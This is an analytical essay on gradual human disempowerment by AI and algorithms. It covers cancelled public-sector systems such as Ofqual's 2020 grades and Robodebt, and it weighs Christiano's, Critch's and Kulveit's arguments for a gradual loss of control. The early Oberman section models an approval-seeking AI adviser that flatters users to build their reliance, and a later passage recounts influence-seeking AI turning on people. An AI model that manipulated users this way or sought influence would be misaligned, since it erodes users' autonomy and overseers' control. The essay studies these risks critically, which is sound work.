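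Companies train their models partly to give answers that people like, so the favourable ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This is better than the users' ratings might suggest, but it also means that the preference model gave little protection.

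### An adviser whose influence grows

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) analyses mathematically what could happen if an adviser learned to seek approval over a long relationship. The paper is purely theoretical and contains no data about real users.

Oberman starts from the common view that an AI that only gives advice is safe because people can ignore it. The example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't reconstruct the route herself. She could have ignored any single instruction, but she has lost the habit of doing so.

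In the model, ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds her reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The term 1 − ε is the share of her behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so her reliance grows more slowly as it increases.

The adviser's reward is the approval of the woman it advises. In each round, it can give her the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes her more reliant on it, for example by flattering her. The less helpful answer earns less approval in that round. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it higher, so the extra reliance earns more approval in every later round.

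In his numerical example, the less helpful answer costs 0.1 units of approval and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. That adds 0.01 units to each later round, and the adviser values each round's approval at 95% of the round before. With n rounds left, the return is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

In a session of 15 rounds, 14 remain after the first, and the return is 0.097, slightly less than the cost. With 16 rounds, the return is 0.102, slightly more than the cost. One extra round therefore changes the adviser's best strategy, although its reward stays the same. A company that tested the adviser only in short sessions would miss this change.

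Oberman's formulas imply that, if the session had no end and reliance never faded, this adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. It would then just answer her questions, because it would gain too little from building more reliance. A more patient adviser would keep building reliance for longer.

The example shows that an approval-seeking adviser could have a reason to encourage reliance without anyone intending it, and that this depends on the length of the relationship. It doesn't show that any existing chatbot behaves this way. Oberman chose the numbers for illustration and assumed the link between reliance and approval. The high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations with Claude are consistent with that link, but they come from single conversations, so they don't show anyone's reliance growing.

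The model also leaves out ways people resist advice or make good use of it. A driver told to turn left might work out that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but in the model she can only follow the advice or do what she would have done anyway. An obviously bad answer also does not make her trust the adviser less, because reliance in the model only fades gradually. Experiments on algorithm aversion found that people do react to bad advice, and the poor ratings from regretful Claude users suggest the same. Such reactions would limit the adviser's influence, at least when users could tell that the advice was bad.

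## Reversibility: how control was taken back and at what cost

The software company that retired Cursor did not go back to writing its code by hand, because its developers still had Claude Code. Replacing a tool is easier than ceasing to delegate the work. Reversibility is how far people can undo that delegation, and it depends on whether they can switch the system off and whether doing so restores the earlier state.

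X's users could turn off the algorithmic feed in a moment, but they still followed the accounts it had led them to. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem at America's National Eating Disorders Association. Shortly after the association fired its hotline staff, activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving people harmful advice. The association withdrew Tessa, but that alone did not bring back the staff.

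### What makes reversal costly

In Arkansas, an algorithm set how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many lost hours they relied on, and one asked the state to go back to having a person assess her needs. The state resisted, and stopped using the algorithm only after three years and a court ruling. Officials then had to hurriedly find another way to allocate care, which included training people to do the assessments.

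A state that drops an algorithm may also have to change how it plans budgets and pays care agencies, if it bases these on the hours the algorithm assigns. Johnson and colleagues call this a "domino effect" and found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon. Contracts can make leaving harder too. In Indiana, an automated benefits system wrongly cut off thousands of people, but the state's contract still tied it to the supplier, and the two sued each other.

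An owner may also have reasons to keep a system that harms other people. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt, so ending it meant giving them up. A supplier that loses one customer can look for others. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, its maker changed its name to Geolitica. Another company later acquired some of Geolitica's technology and kept versions of it in use.

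Some effects of an automated system persist even after everyone agrees to stop using it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) points out that staff may have entered the system's scores in their records as facts, and may keep using its categories out of habit. This is plausible but hard to document. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", but no independent account shows whether the tool's scores had changed how recruiters judged people. The Dutch childcare benefits affair left clearer evidence. Frimpong cites more than 1,600 cases in which youth services removed children from affected families, and compensation can't restore the time those families lost.

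### The study of cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused by September 2020. Of these, 33 were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 in the rest of Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. About half were for policing and the courts, and 12 were for welfare and detecting benefit fraud.

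Only 31 of these systems had gone into use. Public bodies dropped 12 others during development or after a trial. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition. Some of the police forces covered by these may never have used the technology. The study therefore has about 30 examples of governments taking back control they had fully delegated.

The reasons for the 61 cancellations overlapped. In 31 cases, officials doubted that the system worked. Campaigners had criticised or protested against 26 systems, and journalists had criticised 24. Legal action contributed to 19 cancellations, including nine in which city councils voted to ban a technology. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, so the pressure to cancel often came from outside the agency using the system.

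The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out software for predicting burglaries and other crimes, asked outside researchers to evaluate it, and decided after four years not to continue. Stopping a trial like this is easy because the police have not yet reorganised their work around the software.

Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete and that it is hard to tell how much press coverage influenced a decision. The list also contains only cancelled systems. Journalists may have criticised just as many systems that survived, so the figures can't show which kinds of pressure work.

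Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded at least somewhere. They chose varied, well-documented campaigns, so this is not a typical success rate. Companies abandoned consumer products faster than governments abandoned systems that they used on people who often didn't know about them. Criticism that spread widely got a response much sooner than cases that depended on courts or regulators, which often took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement.

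A later count covers companies as well as governments. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies in October 2025 and found 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the entries. The owners had already put 77 of these into use. The researchers excluded many other suspensions because the system came back. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

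The database includes only cases that became public, mostly systems that had already caused trouble. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems and collected 12 examples of abandoned projects. Most were abandoned before release, usually for practical reasons such as poor data, weak performance or cost. The survey is tiny, but it suggests that the counts miss many of the easiest reversals, those made before a system is released.

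### The 2020 exam grades

In 2020 the British authorities cancelled A-levels because of COVID-19. These exams largely decide which university an English school-leaver can attend. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, still had to produce grades, so it asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. The predictions were generous, on average 12 percentage points better than the 2019 results, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year*. Ofqual wanted the 2020 grades to be worth as much as those of other years, so it used a statistical model to adjust them.

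For most classes, the model used the teachers' rankings but not their predicted grades. It started with the distribution of grades that earlier students at the same school had achieved in the subject. It then adjusted this distribution if the new students had done better or worse in previous exams than their predecessors, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

Suppose a school has 20 mathematics students, and the model gives the class two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail. The two students the teacher ranked highest get As, even if the teacher predicted five As. The student ranked last fails, even if the teacher predicted a D for her.

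Ofqual relied on teachers' own grades for very small classes because a handful of past results is a poor guide to how the next class will do. This favoured private schools, where small classes are more common, because their students more often kept generous grades from their teachers. The model also favoured students at schools with strong past results over equally able students at schools with weak ones.

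Ofqual disputed that the adjustments had favoured richer students. Its *Annex Q* (2020) reports that they were similar in size across socioeconomic groups. The model lowered richer students' grades by more at A and A*, and poorer students' grades by more at lower grades. These averages may be correct, but they don't address the complaint of a student who was much better than anyone her school had taught before. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), an analysis of algorithmic bias, accepts that it was reasonable to correct for a school's habit of over-predicting, but argues that it was unfair to make individual grades follow the school's past results so closely.

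Students received their grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.3%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Students protested, and on 14 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review of the models used across the United Kingdom. The regulators had abandoned the models by 18 August. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although Ofqual had built the model at his government's request and it had worked as designed.

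Each student in England then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), so the few grades that the model had raised stood. Johnson and colleagues treat revising past decisions in this way as rare, because most owners who abandon an algorithm leave its past decisions in place. They found no sign, for instance, that employers had reconsidered CVs that a discarded hiring tool had rejected.

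But the reversal could not provide exam results, because nobody had taken the exams. Without the adjustments, the share of A and A* grades was about 10 percentage points higher, so a top grade from 2020 was no longer comparable with one from 2019. Students whose teachers had predicted cautiously were now at a disadvantage. Universities had also spent several days filling places using the first set of grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, worried in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models, including useful ones, for fear of a similar backlash.

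### Why the grades changed within days

The harm was easy to see because schools had the teachers' predictions, so they knew which grades the model had lowered and by how much. Few people harmed by an algorithm have such a clear record of what they would have got without it.

It also happened to everyone on the same morning. Ofqual had warned in July that it would adjust many grades, but hundreds of thousands of students only learned on 13 August whether theirs were affected. University places were at stake that week, and schools, teachers and parents were ready to help students complain. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, went out over several years to people who often believed that they had made a mistake themselves.

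Finally, the exam boards already held the teachers' grades and could issue those instead without hiring or training anyone. The government also had no savings to lose by switching, unlike Australia's government with Robodebt.

One case can't show which of these conditions was essential. Oregon's child welfare agency had been piloting a risk-scoring tool for four years, and the affected families were scattered, but it decided to drop the tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. A US senator had contacted the agency about racial bias in the tool. Publicity that reaches someone powerful may sometimes be enough to get a tool withdrawn.

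### How long other reversals took

The table compares the exam grades with five cases described earlier. The delay runs from the warning listed to the halt.

| Case | Launch | Early documented warning | Halt | Redress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | 13 August 2020 | 14 August 2020, request for a review | By 18 August 2020 | Higher of the two grades | 4 days at most |
| Zillow Offers | 2018 | 18 October 2021, pause in buying | 2 November 2021, closure announced | The company bore its own losses | 15 days |
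| MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015, class action | August 2015 | Case reviews under a 2017 settlement, $20 million approved in January 2024 | Not clear (same year) |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 (risk model) | March 2017, internal legal memo | October 2018 (nationality input), October 2019 (all-or-nothing rule) | Compensation offer in December 2020 | 19 and 31 months |
| Epic's first sepsis model | 2018 | 2021, Michigan study | Still in use at over 100 organisations in August 2025 | New version in 2022 | At least 4 years |
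| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, in-house legal advice | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, settlements in 2021 and 2026 | About 5 years |

Zillow was losing its own money, and the students could embarrass a government within a week. In the slower cases, the harm fell mostly on people who had less influence or could not easily prove they had been harmed. This pattern fits the findings of Johnson and colleagues, but six cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a rule.

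The table draws on publicised cases, so it probably leaves out many quick reversals. A hospital that notices a bad model in its first week and removes it seldom makes the news. The table also leaves out faulty systems that nobody has noticed yet, whose delays may be longer than any listed here.

The delays also depend on how thoroughly someone has looked for warnings. Robodebt's delay is five years because a public inquiry uncovered legal advice from 2014. It would be nearly three years if counted from the end of 2016, when the scheme was already drawing heavy public criticism. For MiDAS, the warning listed is a lawsuit, which people could bring only after the software had accused them, and an inquiry might have found an earlier warning. For the exam grades, the delay would lengthen to 25 days if counted from 24 July, when Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) announced that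 adjustments would vary by school and subject.

The dates given for redress are only the dates it began. According to Frimpong, Dutch government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. In Arkansas, three people who sued over their lost care hours won $460,000 from the state, but hundreds of others whose care the same algorithm had cut got nothing.

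## The argument from these cases to a gradual loss of control

People eventually withdrew or repaired most of the systems described so far, some within days and others after years. According to the argument for a gradual loss of control, they may not always be able to. The argument draws on cases like these, but its conclusion is about society as a whole, and it needs five premises to get there:

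1. Each decision to delegate is reasonable to whoever makes it.
2. Delegating weakens people's ability to notice and correct errors.
3. Competition penalises those who hold back.
4. These losses add up across institutions.
5. Beyond some point, people cannot reverse them.

If all five premises are true, people could lose control of important matters without any dramatic failure and without anyone choosing it. The premises build on one another, so doubts about them accumulate. Someone who is 80% confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 33% confident of all five (0.8⁵). Her confidence in the conclusion may be higher, because people could also lose control in ways that don't require all five premises.

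### Four versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an early version of this argument, *What Failure Looks Like*, in 2019. He argues that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they can't. For example, it can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and raise people's wealth on paper more easily than their real control over resources. For a while, people notice and correct the worst of these measures, but eventually the systems' effects become too complicated for people to judge. This gradual loss of control is only half of Christiano's account. In the other half, training produces systems that seek influence and then suddenly turn on people, perhaps during a war or natural disaster.

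In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, looks for the cause of lost control in the interactions among many systems and companies. He imagines companies that automate their management step by step. The most automated ones grow fastest and trade mainly with one another, until their combined activity uses up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water. Shutting down one company would change little, because another would take over its business. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues regardless of who carries it out.

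*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. The paper suggests that this need matters more than most of us realise, because we have never lived without it. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending, which wages largely support, accounts for about 70%. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to. People's loss of influence in one area could also spread to others, since companies that had replaced their workers could spend their growing wealth on changing the law.

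Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably, perhaps on public payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. This version of the argument hardly depends on people failing to notice errors, because a tax office that ran perfectly on software would still have stopped needing its staff.

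*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, gives the shortest version of the argument. In its account, software begins by writing emails and ends up running departments and supply chains, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. The paper compares the result to the electricity grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. It argues that governments also have a military motive to keep AI, because one that removed it from its armed forces would be weaker than rivals that kept it. The paper supports none of this with documented cases.

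Each version resembles something that has already happened, but the resemblance is only partial.

| Version | Closest documented case | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Facebook's ranking by engagement | Staff could still see the harm and had tested a repair |
| Critch | The two booksellers' pricing programs | Either seller could end the spiral, and one did |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Robodebt, whose victims had little influence | The government still needed voters and taxpayers |
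| Hendrycks and colleagues | Arkansas's home-care algorithm, which officials struggled to replace | They did replace it |

### How well the cases support the premises

A delegation can be reasonable because the evidence supports it, or only because it serves the people making it. Sweden's breast-screening trial tested the software before anyone had to rely on it. Hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model without local validation had no such evidence, and Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite legal warnings. Those decisions were reasonable only in the second sense, because they saved money or effort. The cases strongly support the premise that each delegation was reasonable in that sense, but the premise then covers almost anything people do on purpose. The distinction also affects the remedy, because ordinary diligence can prevent a delegation that the evidence doesn't support,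 but not one that everybody has good grounds to accept.

There is good evidence that delegation makes errors harder for individuals to notice. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions, Cigna's doctors signed denials without reading the files, and programmers who learned with an AI assistant were weakest at finding errors. The evidence on experienced endoscopists is mixed. But delegation can make errors easier for an institution to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias in the hospital software because it had given every patient a score, whereas doctors' informal impressions of who needs help leave no such record. An institution benefits only if it examines its records or lets someone else do so.

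Competition explains less of what happened than the argument requires. Facebook's staff feared losing users, but the Australian, Dutch and Michigan agencies had no competitors. Zillow and Knight Capital did have competitors, but they lost large sums because they relied on software they could not manage.

Competition can penalise caution when firms don't bear the full cost of their mistakes. Suppose a human check costs $5 a case and prevents an error in one case out of 100, and each error does $800 of damage. The check then prevents $8 of damage per case on average. A firm that bears all the damage gains $3 a case by checking. A firm that bears only a quarter of it loses $3 a case, because it spends $5 to save $2, and a rival that skips the check can undercut it. Zillow was like the first firm because it bore its own losses. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim is closer to the second, because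 most patients don't appeal.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to grow. Companies can copy software for the price of the computing power, while people take years to train, and employers must follow rules on wages, safety and taxes that don't apply to AI. The researchers also describe how the loss of control can begin before the software works. If students expect AI to read scans in ten years' time, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals may then need the AI whether or not it is good enough. These predictions are sensible, but the documented cases don't test them.

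Losses of control add up most obviously when many institutions use the same product. A flaw in NarxCare's score could affect patients in most American states. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that a loss of control in one institution makes it harder for others to put things right. The cases mostly show institutions correcting each other. University researchers exposed the weaknesses of Epic's model, and a court case helped to end Robodebt. Australia's tribunal and Ombudsman failed to stop it for years, but not because they had delegated their own work to software. None of the cases includes a court or regulator that missed a fault because it relied on a similar system, which would be better evidence for the claim.

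The claim that people eventually cannot reverse these losses has the least support. In Arkansas, reversal was slow and expensive, but it happened. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI might lead to extinction or a comparable disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, dependence, temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control is not enough, and even a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that the loss is permanent.

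They therefore distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. A country might have handed over a great deal and still be fairly safe, provided that it could replace the software and the officials who chose it. They also separate the ways in which AI could lead to an existential outcome, by which they mean extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. In simplified form:

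P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery from it) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

A purely gradual loss of control belongs in the last term. Someone who estimates only the chance of an AI catastrophe and its aftermath is in effect setting that term to zero. But the term can't be estimated from evidence about catastrophes.

People depend on the electricity grid without having lost control of it. No modern country could do without the grid for long, but engineers repair it, governments regulate it, and voters can replace those governments. The grid is therefore a poor example of the point of no return that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

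But the lack of irreversible cases is only weak evidence that none will occur, because people mostly discover faults where someone can still object.

### Objections and replies

Many of these systems did harm because they didn't work, not because they were too capable. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, criticises policy debates for assuming that AI does what its makers claim. It sorts failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, faults that emerge after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do. If MiDAS and Epic's first model are failures of these kinds, the remedy is testing and consumer protection, and the two cases are weak evidence about a future in which software works very well.

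Defenders of the argument can accept this, because their concern is that people kept using the software for years. Better software might make that more likely. Nurses learn to check an alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they may learn not to check one that is wrong once in a thousand times. Software can also do harm while working well for its owner, as the pricing programs did when they learned to keep prices high. The objection does show that the harm done by faulty software is not enough to infer a loss of control over highly capable systems.

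Another objection is that power passed to other people, not to machines. Robodebt gave a ministry more power over benefit recipients, and PxDx gave an insurer more power over patients. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that most of the debate is about AI concentrating power in a small group of people. They reply that those people may hand much of it to AI systems, whose work could be too fast, extensive and complex for anyone to oversee. An executive also has less choice if her company can survive only by matching its automated rivals. That may come true, but so far the objection fits the cases better, because Facebook's managers, Australia's ministers and Knight Capital all had the power to stop their systems.

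Some AI safety researchers, including Christiano, doubt that people would lose out to machines if every owner's AI served her faithfully. Such an AI, they argue, would warn its owner if competition was leading to an outcome she would hate, and help her reach agreements with her rivals to avoid it. A few owners might still gain great power over everyone else, and some of these researchers consider that the more likely danger. Legal warnings did not stop Robodebt, which is a reason not to expect too much from good advice. But Robodebt is also an example of what these researchers fear, since a few people used a system they controlled against many who had no say in it.

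Institutions did correct most of these systems, which is a serious problem for the view that people are already losing control. Defenders of that view can point out that the corrections came fastest where the people losing out had influence. This roughly fits the account of Kulveit and colleagues, who think institutions look after people partly because they need them. But politics without any AI would probably produce the same pattern.

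A better reply is that the corrections depended on evidence from outside the systems. Teachers' predicted grades exposed Ofqual's adjustments, patients' records exposed the Epic model's errors, and payslips disproved Robodebt's averages. If teachers had used Ofqual's model to predict grades, students would have had nothing to compare their results with. This kind of independent check has begun to weaken at the software company that doubled its output, where AI now reviews most of the code that AI writes. People there still review most changes too, but their review covers less than it did.

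Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to adapt. AI may improve quickly in the laboratory, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and supervising it to become a large part of many jobs. Slow adoption also makes faults easier to detect. As long as some clinics still have two radiologists read every scan, researchers can compare their results with those of clinics that use AI.

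However, slow adoption only helps if people use the time to correct problems, and many organisations kept Epic's original model for years after the Michigan study. Adoption can also be fast, as in the software company's shift to AI-written code. Speed alone doesn't determine whether people can keep control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. They point out that control may remain adequate while this gap widens, and that the gap may already be unsafe even if it isn't widening.

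Finally, doctors missed sepsis and officials refused valid claims long before they had software, so an algorithm should be compared with the people it replaces. Wrong advice from a human expert can mislead doctors as much as wrong advice from an AI system. Most people have also never had much control over a tax office or an insurer.

This is a good reason not to count every algorithmic error as a loss. But the argument depends more on what limits errors than on how many there are. Robodebt could do so much damage partly because it was no longer limited by how many files staff could investigate. Staff may also refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have done terrible things, but observe that even the worst relied on people, who therefore kept some influence. Köbis and colleagues' experiments on cheating give this some support, since machines were far more likely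 than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

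One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel powerless, lose the ability to shape their own lives or become mentally weaker. The panel did not place this risk among the five most severe. The experts also estimated how likely each risk would be to cause catastrophic harm if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. They gave every risk at least a 5% chance, but only five risks more than 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%.

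The experts were more worried about AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands. They gave this an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new precautions and 11% with them. When everyone chose their three main concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included it, a larger share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. These ratings fit the objection that power is passing to other people. A separate category, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, ranked eighth among the main concerns but only 20th for severity.

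For nearly all the risks, the experts judged that users and the public were the most exposed, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible for prevention. When developers don't bear the consequences of the harm, competition can put the careful ones at a disadvantage.

The percentages deserve little weight as forecasts. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. But the survey may also have understated the risk of a gradual loss of control, because five years is a short time for such a process and the scale covered harms such as deaths, financial losses and rights violations, but not loss of control itself. The researchers also note that security disasters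 may be easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change.

The panel's figure for loss of agency combines estimates of quite different dangers, as the experts' comments show. One expert, who thought cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment, put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10%, or 5% with precautions. Another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to turn them off.
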